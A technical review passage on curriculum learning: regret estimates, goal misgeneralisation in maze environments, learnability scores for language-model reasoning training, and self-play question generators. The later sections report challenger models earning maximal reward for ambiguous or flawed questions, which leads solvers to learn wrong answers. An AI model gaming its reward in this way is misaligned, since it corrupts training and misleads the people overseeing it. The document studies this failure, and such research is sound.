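| Environment | Reward | Wrong goal | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
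| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish on the same tile | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys for their own sake | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, a student that trains only on levels with 3 keys can learn to pick up every key, because it can use them all. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, a student with this habit makes long detours for keys it can never use. In Cheese on a Dish, the student's input shows the position of the dish in six layers but that of the cheese in only one, which encourages the student to learn the wrong goal.

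The share α ranged from 10^-5 to 10^-1, with 0 and 1 as extra baselines. Students trained with domain randomisation, robust PLR or ACCEL for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and then played 256 revealing levels. ACCEL applied 12 small edits to a level, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or the dish or changed the number of keys or chests. ACCEL could therefore turn one revealing level into many similar ones, but could not make an ordinary level revealing.

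Robust PLR and ACCEL each used two estimates of regret:

Max-latest = highest return so far on the level − student's current average return

Oracle-latest = best possible return on the level − student's current average return

Max-latest resembles MaxMC but does not use the critic. The oracle in the two cheese environments uses a path-finding algorithm to calculate the best possible return from the shortest route. In Keys and Chests, it uses a program that compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

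The two estimates differ only in their first term, so comparing them isolates the effect of not knowing the best return. Because moves in these mazes have no random effects, no attempt can earn more than the best possible return. Max-latest can therefore be lower than oracle-latest but never higher.

### When regret found the rare levels

With domain randomisation, students in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests learned the wrong goal when fewer than about 10% of the training levels were revealing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The students were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels. On revealing levels, they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

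The regret-based curricula usually trained on revealing levels more often than random sampling would have, and their students learned the right goal at shares where domain randomisation failed. In Cheese in the Corner, PLR and ACCEL both succeeded at a share of 1% with either estimate, and some combinations succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust at every positive share tested in all three environments. PLR with max-latest was the least robust combination overall.

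At the smallest share, 10^-5, ACCEL would draw only about 16 revealing levels at random in a run of 200 million training steps. The published settings imply that it draws about 1.6 million random levels in such a run, assuming one level for each of the 256 simulated copies of the environment. Domain randomisation would draw about as many revealing levels, but ACCEL can keep and multiply them.

A test with different edits supports this explanation. In one variant, the last edit resampled the cheese's position, placing it in the corner (or on the dish) with probability 1 − α. Most edits to a revealing level therefore produced an ordinary one, and this variant did worse than the main version of ACCEL.

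PLR and ACCEL took about 80 minutes to run in the cheese environments, compared with about 40 for domain randomisation. But in Cheese on a Dish, training with domain randomisation for longer did not close the performance gap. It still misgeneralised after 1.5 billion steps at low shares where most of the regret-based curricula had succeeded within 200 million.

How easily a student learns the wrong goal also depends on what it sees. When the dish, like the cheese, appeared in only one layer of the input, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small values of α. Showing the dish in more layers made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based curricula. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that conspicuous features had a similar influence. They trained agents to reach an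 object with a particular colour and shape, then let them choose between two other objects. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did.

The researchers also tried a score that favoured low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored levels for most values of α, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. Students trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels. When PLR and ACCEL used regret estimates, they quickly removed impossible levels from their stores.

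### The failure in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomisation. This was also the only environment where curricula using max-latest did not select revealing levels disproportionately often. With the oracle, ACCEL learned the right goal there even at the smallest positive share. Neither score uses the critic, and the method and its edits were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the estimate of the best return.

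According to the paper, a student rarely gets a high return on a revealing level by chance, because chests are much scarcer there. The highest recorded return is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low as well. The invented numbers below show how this can reverse the ranking. They are calculated without discounting, for levels where the student can reach every key and chest.

| Level | Best possible return | Highest return so far | Current average | Oracle-latest | Max-latest |
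|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Revealing: 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The student has much more to learn on the revealing level, but it has never opened more than one chest there. Max-latest treats that single chest as the best possible result and ranks the ordinary level first.

Lucky attempts correct this kind of error much faster when there is only one thing to find. If a student reaches the cheese in 30% of its attempts at a revealing level, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success brings the highest return close to the true maximum. If it instead has an independent 30% chance of opening each of three chests, it opens all three in only 2.7% of attempts and has a 24% chance of doing so at least once in ten. The student earns 30% of the available reward on average in both cases,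 but max-latest is much more likely to underestimate regret in the second.

A new level may get fewer than ten attempts. As in the 2021 maze experiments, a student that used all its time completed only one attempt per block of experience (128 steps here), assuming that each level ran in one simulated copy. After one attempt, the highest return and the average are equal, so max-latest is zero however large the true regret is, and the level may never enter the store. Cheese on a Dish is less affected because reaching the dish ends the attempt, so several attempts can fit in one block.

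ACCEL's greater flexibility probably made the error more harmful. If ordinary levels have the highest estimates, ACCEL fills its store with edited copies of them, leaving less room for revealing levels. The researchers also think the biased estimates harmed ACCEL more than they harmed PLR. As in the key mazes, domain randomisation at least does not filter out the revealing levels.

ACCEL's search makes misranking worse, but it does not exploit inflated scores, because max-latest never exceeds oracle-latest. ACCEL copies levels whose scores may be roughly right and neglects those whose scores are far too low. Mead and colleagues describe the same weakness in MaxMC, and Samvelyan warns that misestimated regret can make a generator overlook informative challenges.

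The comparison with the oracle is good evidence that the missing best return caused the failure, but it does not show how the scores went wrong on individual levels. The researchers could have checked this directly, because their program calculates the exact best return in Keys and Chests. Plotting max-latest against oracle-latest for ordinary and revealing levels would show how often the ranking reverses and whether the ranking improves as the student replays a level.

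Generating more revealing levels can compensate for a poor score. In another variant of ACCEL, the last edit could change the kind of level freely, and the store filled with revealing levels even at α = 0, with either estimate. But in Keys and Chests, that edit produced levels with 10 keys and 3 chests half of the time, so even an uninformative score would have left many revealing levels in the store. The result therefore does not show that max-latest had become reliable. A designer who doesn't know what the wrong goal might be also may not know which edits to allow.

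The researchers suggest estimating the best return with a separate policy, as PAIRED does, or with the predictions of a value network. A separate policy could fail as PAIRED did in the key mazes. If both agents learned to collect unnecessary keys, the difference between their returns would be small on the levels that should reveal the mistake. A value network trained on the student's own attempts could similarly underestimate the best return on those levels, because it would have few examples of high returns there to learn from.

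The researchers expect regret-based training to become more useful as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable generator should be better at finding or constructing rare, high-regret levels. The oracle results support this, because ACCEL was more robust than PLR when both had the correct best return. But in Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse despite its better search when it used max-latest to estimate regret. A more capable generator would therefore also need a better estimate of regret.

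### Correct rewards, early goals and learnability

The theorems and experiments assume that the reward favours the right goal on every revealing level, though the designer does not have to know what the wrong goal is or which levels would expose it. This assumption is easy to satisfy when the reward is for touching a piece of cheese. In a more complicated task, the reward may be wrong in unusual situations that the designer never considered. A curriculum that searches for high regret could then concentrate on those situations and train the student to follow the faulty reward.

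The student must also be able to train on revealing levels. If they never occur and no edit can produce them, a curriculum cannot select them using either estimate. The researchers therefore assume a wide space of training levels, for example from a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

The point at which the curriculum finds the revealing levels may also matter. Brown and Young trained 96 agents in two stages of 3 million steps each, usually with a different goal object in each stage, and compared them with 12 agents trained in only one stage. The preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not have. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the second goal's new feature less.

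A mouse that first learns to go to the corner might be hard to retrain for a similar reason, even if a max-latest score eventually becomes accurate enough to select the right mazes. But Brown and Young did not use adaptive curricula, and their agents switched completely from one goal to the next. Their results make this kind of delay worth testing but do not show that it contributed to the failure in Keys and Chests.

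The researchers did not test learnability either, although they note that it might help if it led to more training on revealing levels. It could do so in Cheese in the Corner if the mouse sometimes found the cheese by accident. A revealing maze that the mouse solves 10% of the time has a learnability of 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for an ordinary maze that it solves 99% of the time. If the mouse never found the cheese in a revealing maze, that maze's learnability would be zero, and the score would miss it just as max-latest does.

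SFL would also struggle when revealing levels are very rare. If only one level in 100,000 is revealing, a draw of 5,000 random levels, as in JaxNav, would include one only about one time in 20, and SFL would keep it for only one round. SFL would also need a different version of its score for Keys and Chests, because a student can open between zero and three chests and so has no single success rate.

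## Learnability scores in the training of language models

A mathematics question with a known answer has a single success rate p, unlike a level in Keys and Chests. Since 2025, researchers have used p(1 − p) to choose such questions when training language models to reason by reinforcement learning. Each question is a level, the language model is the student, and each answer it generates is an episode. A checker, such as a program that compares the final number with an answer key, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.

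### Why equal rewards teach nothing

Many of these models learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. It generates several answers to the same question and compares them with each other:

Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model, although generating the answers still took computing time. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability that a group of G answers is wasted in this way:

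p^G + (1 − p)^G

With 16 answers, this is about 0.003% at a success rate of 0.5, 19% at 0.1 or 0.9, and 85% at 0.01 or 0.99.

The ProCuRL derivation of p(1 − p) assumes that a student learns nothing from failure. This is nearly true of GRPO, because a wrong answer provides a training signal only if another answer in its group is right.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) reports that several large training systems apply the same idea. DAPO drops questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and Llama 4 drops questions with zero advantage. Kimi k1.5 instead samples questions in proportion to the model's failure rate, 1 − p, which equals regret if every question is solvable.

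### Choosing questions by measured learnability

Foster and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much one small update on a question can raise the model's expected reward. For methods that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the limit is approximately:

Improvement ≤ β·K·p(1 − p)

Here β is the learning rate, and K measures how strongly the answers' probabilities respond to changes in the model's parameters. The limit implies that the model can't learn much from a question with almost no learnability, but not that it learns a lot from a highly learnable one. In a direct check, learnability correlated with the squared size of the gradient, which determines the improvement from a small update. The correlation coefficients ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 on one set of questions and from 0.31 to 0.71 on another, depending on the training method.

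Their algorithm, LILO, repeats the following at every training step:

1. Draw four times as many random questions as the step needs.
2. Let the model answer each one 8 times and compute p(1 − p) from the results.
3. Train on the quarter of the questions with the highest scores.

The LILO experiments used two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. GSM8K contains about 8,000 grade-school problems, MATH 12,000 competition problems, and ORZ57K 57,000 mixed ones. VinePPO is a version of PPO that replaces the critic with extra sampled answers. The third column shows how many times fewer steps LILO needed to match the best accuracy of ordinary training.

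| Training method | Questions | Reduction in steps | Final test accuracy without LILO | Final test accuracy with LILO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 2.5 times | 19.1% | 21.8% |
| PPO | GSM8K | 1.9 times | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| VinePPO | MATH | 3.2 times | 22.8% | 24.9% |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 3.3 times | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 1.5 times | 35.5% | 37.1% |

Counting steps slightly overstates LILO's savings. With PPO, each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the 2.5-fold saving in steps on MATH is about a twofold saving in time. LILO also generated about 1.6 times as many answers in total to reach the same accuracy. Training on all of the extra answers came close to LILO's results but took much longer.

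The gains are consistent in direction, but Foster and colleagues lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed to calculate error bars. They also found that LILO barely improved a model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning, although it kept finding questions that the model answered inconsistently. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones.

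SFL's practice of keeping a store of learnable levels for 50 updates did not work for language models either. When half of each batch came from a store, the model overfitted to the stored questions, even when LILO refreshed the store every 5 steps. A maze generator can supply millions of levels, whereas GSM8K has only a few thousand questions. Choosing new questions at every step avoided this overfitting but required measuring success rates constantly.

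### Predicted success rates

Measuring a model's success rate on each question becomes impractical when the pool is very large. Mahrooghi and colleagues used OpenMathReasoning, which has more than 3 million problems. Their largest model trained on fewer than a tenth of them, so most of the pool had no recorded results for that model. A second, smaller network can instead predict from a question's text how well the model will do. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), an earlier method, predicts the success rate and picks questions with predictions close to 0.5.

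This brings back the problem suspected in JaxNav's critic, because a predictor that cannot tell two kinds of question apart will predict their average. Mahrooghi and colleagues derive how much this distorts learnability. For a set of questions that look alike to the predictor, with success rates that have mean m and variance v:

Average true learnability = m(1 − m) − v

The table applies this formula to three sets of questions, each with a mean success rate of 0.5.

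| Success rates in the set | Learnability computed from the mean | True average learnability | Wasted groups of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 19% |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the model either always fails or always solves each question, but the predicted success rate of 0.5 gives the set the highest possible score. Answering more questions of this kind would not correct the prediction, because 0.5 is their average success rate.

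Goldilocks, the method that Mahrooghi and colleagues propose, trains the predictor on a different target. After the model has answered a question 16 times, the predictor learns to output √(p(1 − p)), where p is the measured success rate. On the set in the last row, every measured value is 0, so the predictor learns to output 0. At each selection, Goldilocks scores 8 random questions and usually picks the one with the highest prediction. One time in five it picks at random, so that the predictor also gets feedback on questions whose predictions may be too low.

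The next table shows accuracy on held-out problems after equal numbers of training steps.

| Model | GRPO with random questions | PCL | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% |

PCL did worse than random choice for four of the five models. During the training of Qwen2.5-7B, PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did, but it produced considerably more wasted groups. The formula predicts this result if PCL was mixing easy and hard questions. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the prediction target, because the two methods also used different settings. Training the same predictor on each target separately, with everything else equal, would isolate it.

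Goldilocks can still pick questions whose learnability it overestimates. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain better questions, but also more likely to contain ones that the predictor overrates. Raising the pool from 8 candidates to 16 or 32 did not improve accuracy, which was 44.6%, 43.8% and 44.0% respectively, although differences of this size may be partly due to chance. On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems where questions come up repeatedly, a method that keeps a running record for each question beat Goldilocks on the largest model, by 38.9% to 36.0%. Goldilocks did better on the other four models.

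### When the checker is wrong

So far the reward has been correct. Real checkers make mistakes, because a set of software tests can miss a bug and an answer key can contain an error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by two error rates. Let a be the probability that it accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a right one. If the model's true success rate is p, the rate that the checker reports is:

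q = a + J·p, where J = 1 − a − b

J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdict is unrelated to the answer, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A curriculum can compute only q(1 − q). The table gives the results for four checkers.

| Checker | Measured learnability at p = 0 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rejects half of right answers | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
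| Accepts half of wrong answers | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Decides by coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A question that the checker grades by coin toss always has the highest possible learnability, whether or not the model can answer it. If the checker's only error is to reject half of the right answers, the score is highest once the model has mastered the question. As with the coin-flip level, more attempts don't fix this, because they make the estimate of the measured pass rate q more precise without bringing it closer to the true success rate p.

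For a simplified GRPO learner that chooses between a good and a bad answer, Rad and colleagues also derive how fast the success rate rises:

Speed of improvement = η·J·[p(1 − p)]² / √(q(1 − q))

η is a constant that includes the learning rate. The true learnability is in the numerator and the measured learnability in the denominator. With a perfect checker the two are equal, and improvement is fastest at p = 0.5, which supports the use of the score. With J = 0, the model does not improve on average, even though its groups contain both rewards and the updates are not zero. With J below 0, it gets worse.

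Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Their theory predicts that, as long as J stays positive, errors mainly slow learning down without changing where it ends. This is reassuring for training on a fixed mix of questions, but a curriculum can change the mix. Suppose a checker grades 2% of the questions by coin toss, another 6% have a true success rate near one half, and the rest have learnability scores close to zero. Training only on high-scoring questions then makes the randomly graded ones a quarter of the curriculum, and half of it once the model has mastered two thirds of the correctly graded ones. The experiments varied the checker's errors but did not measure how often a curriculum would concentrate on them.

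If the answer key is wrong and the model always gives the right answer, the measured success rate p is 0. Learnability, p(1 − p), is then also 0, so a curriculum based on it drops the question, whereas a curriculum based on 1 − p gives the question the highest weight. But if the model gives the right answer half of the time and the key's wrong answer the other half, learnability is at its maximum, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

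The theoretical case for letting a model choose its own problems does not account for these errors. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that must reach an error rate of ε. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the correct solutions, and let d be the complexity of the model class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training without a curriculum requires about d·C/ε generated answers, while a model that uses a checker to decide where to train requires about d·C + d/ε. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000·d compared with 200·d. The proof requires a checker that accepts every correct answer and no incorrect ones. It also does not use p(1 − p), so it supports adaptive choice in general more than it supports that score.

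### When a model writes the questions

A model rewarded for writing questions of intermediate difficulty is a learned generator, like the one in PAIRED. It can produce new flawed questions, not just find those already in a fixed set.

R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the challenger's reward as:

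Reward = 1 − 2·|s − 0.5|

Here s is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when half of the answers match it. The invented examples below show other ways to produce that result.

| Question | Ten answers by the solver | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and moderately hard | 5 right, 5 different wrong ones | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ambiguous, with two possible readings | 5 for each reading | 0.5 | 1 |
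| Sound, with a tempting mistake | 2 right, 5 with the same mistake, 3 others | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sound, but the solver always makes the same mistake | 10 identical wrong ones | 1 | 0 |

The challenger earns the same reward for each of the first three questions, but only the first is useful. The most common answer to the third is wrong, and the solver then trains to repeat it. The last question has high regret, but the challenger earns nothing for it. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes such confident agreement on wrong solutions as a shared weakness of systems in which a model supervises itself.

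Later measurements suggest that flawed questions accumulate. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 200 random questions from each of R-Zero's five rounds. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates that the accuracy of the answers used as the key fell from 79% to 63% in R-Zero, and from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images.

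Exploitation would produce this pattern, but hard questions may also be harder to write without mistakes, in which case a challenger that aims for harder questions will write more invalid ones. The judge may also have rejected some valid but difficult questions.

R-Zero filters questions by how consistent the solver's answers are before training on them. The same audit found that only 27.6% of the questions that passed this filter in the fifth round were valid. An invalid question was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The filter depends on the same kind of information as the reward, so this is fairly direct evidence that selecting questions by agreement among the solver's answers favours flawed ones. Comparing the rewards for valid and invalid questions within each round would show whether the challenger received higher rewards for the flawed ones.

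The researchers also tested whether invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 1,273 questions, both containing the same 766 valid questions. One set also had 507 invalid questions, and the other had repaired versions of them with similar difficulty. The researchers conclude that the invalid questions do contribute to the decline.

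Other systems try to protect the score. In *WIST* (2026), a challenger writes questions and answers from a web document, and a solver answers the questions without seeing the document. The challenger's reward peaks when the solver's success rate is 0.5, but the challenger receives a penalty for invalid questions. The penalty helps only with flaws that the validity test can detect.

In the coding version of *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the model that proposes problems earns a reward of 1 when the solver's program passes some but not all of the tests. If a problem included one faulty test that no correct program could pass, the proposer would keep earning this reward for it, however good the solver became. This is an inference from the rule, not a measured result.

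*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains one model both to propose coding tasks that maximise learnability and to solve them. Running the code gives the correct result, which avoids the errors of majority voting but does not ensure that a task is worth learning. The audits of R-Zero and VisPlay do not cover this system, so they do not show whether its proposer earned reward for flawed tasks.

Searching for high scores can work when a program generates both the question and its answer. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a curriculum for puzzles, mathematics and graph problems. The method is much like ACCEL, but it changes the settings of a puzzle generator and estimates regret from the answers that GRPO has already produced. On DICE, one of the five tasks, it reached 71.8 in long training runs, compared with 33.3 for the baselines. Experiments that removed parts of the method suggested that the regret-guided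 changes were the main reason for the improvement.

### A language model that writes game levels

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the student is a game-playing agent in Craftax, and a language model writes its levels as Python programs. A program can place resources and monsters, give the agent equipment, change the rules of combat and set a goal. Learnability scores determine which levels the agent replays and which earlier level the language model should modify next, but they are not used to train the language model. A level is a candidate for modification if the agent solves it at least half of the time and all its modified versions so far have had success rates below 25%.

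After two billion steps, agents trained in this way had an average return of 48.6 in the ordinary game. The best alternative was training on the ordinary game with no curriculum, which returned 41.6 and which neither PLR nor SFL beat. PLR and SFL could choose only among random terrains, whereas the language model could also change the rules and starting equipment.

Learnability accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers chose the level to modify at random, the return fell only to 46.4, but success against one late enemy fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. Replay still used learnability in that test. The return fell much further, to 42.8, when the language model could set goals but not change the world, and to 41.1 when the model received no information about earlier levels or the agent's progress.

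Success rates in the project were also misleading because agents pursued Craftax's many small rewards, for things like eating and collecting wood, instead of the goal of the level. A low success rate then meant that the agent was ignoring the goal, not that the level was too hard, so the language model adjusted the difficulty for the wrong reason. This error is separate from those caused by sampling, prediction or a faulty checker. To correct it, the researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the ordinary game.

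They also acknowledge the problem of coin-flip levels, which is more likely here than in a fixed maze because each program creates a new layout for every episode. If half the layouts have iron within reach and the other half have none, even a fully trained agent succeeds only half the time.

The researchers also report that the average success rate across the training levels stayed near 0.5, which they take as a sign that the difficulty matched the agent's ability. The argument of Mahrooghi and colleagues applies here too, because a mixture of levels the agent has mastered and levels it cannot solve can have the same average. Confirming the match would require success rates for individual levels, or preferably for individual layouts.

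### Forecasting the effects of practice

To address chance outcomes, *Dreaming in Code* suggests adding learning progress, the recent change in the success rate. A level that depends on luck has no lasting change and would drop in priority. Neither learning progress nor learnability measures how practice on one task prepares the student for others. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) starts from learning progress and addresses this gap.

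They wrote 256 goals for Craftax and asked a language model, before training began, which goals would help with which others. The curriculum then ranks goals by:

Priority = |recent change in success rate|^ρ × (importance of the goal + α × predicted benefit to other goals)

The exponent ρ sets how much differences in progress matter, and α sets the weight of the forecast. A goal the agent has never reached shows no progress, so the language model also forecasts which skills would indicate that the agent is ready to try it. A tenth of the training uses goals chosen this way.

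The forecasts helped most when there was a single target goal. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with forecasts reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. Agents that practised only the target goal never succeeded. Learning progress alone was a weak baseline in this test, because without forecasts it gave no basis for preferring one auxiliary goal to another. Results varied a lot between the five runs.

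When all 256 goals counted equally, the forecasts sped up early learning but made little difference by the end of training. They had a lasting effect only for agents that could reuse behaviour learned for other goals as a subroutine. Those agents succeeded in 31.3% of attempts on average with forecasts and 25.5% without. Curricula based on learning progress, with or without forecasts, also beat one that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty. That curriculum used a fixed band of success rates, as Florensa and colleagues had, so the result is evidence against the general idea behind learnability more than against p(1 − p) itself.

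The language model predicted which goals help with which others. To test whether the content of these predictions mattered, Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the goal names in them, and some of the benefit remained. In the successful runs they examined, the shuffled predictions still happened to favour a useful preparatory goal, such as getting a wooden pickaxe before placing a furnace. Predictions may therefore be useful even if they identify only one or two important preparatory goals, so the gains in success do not show that most of the predicted relations were correct.
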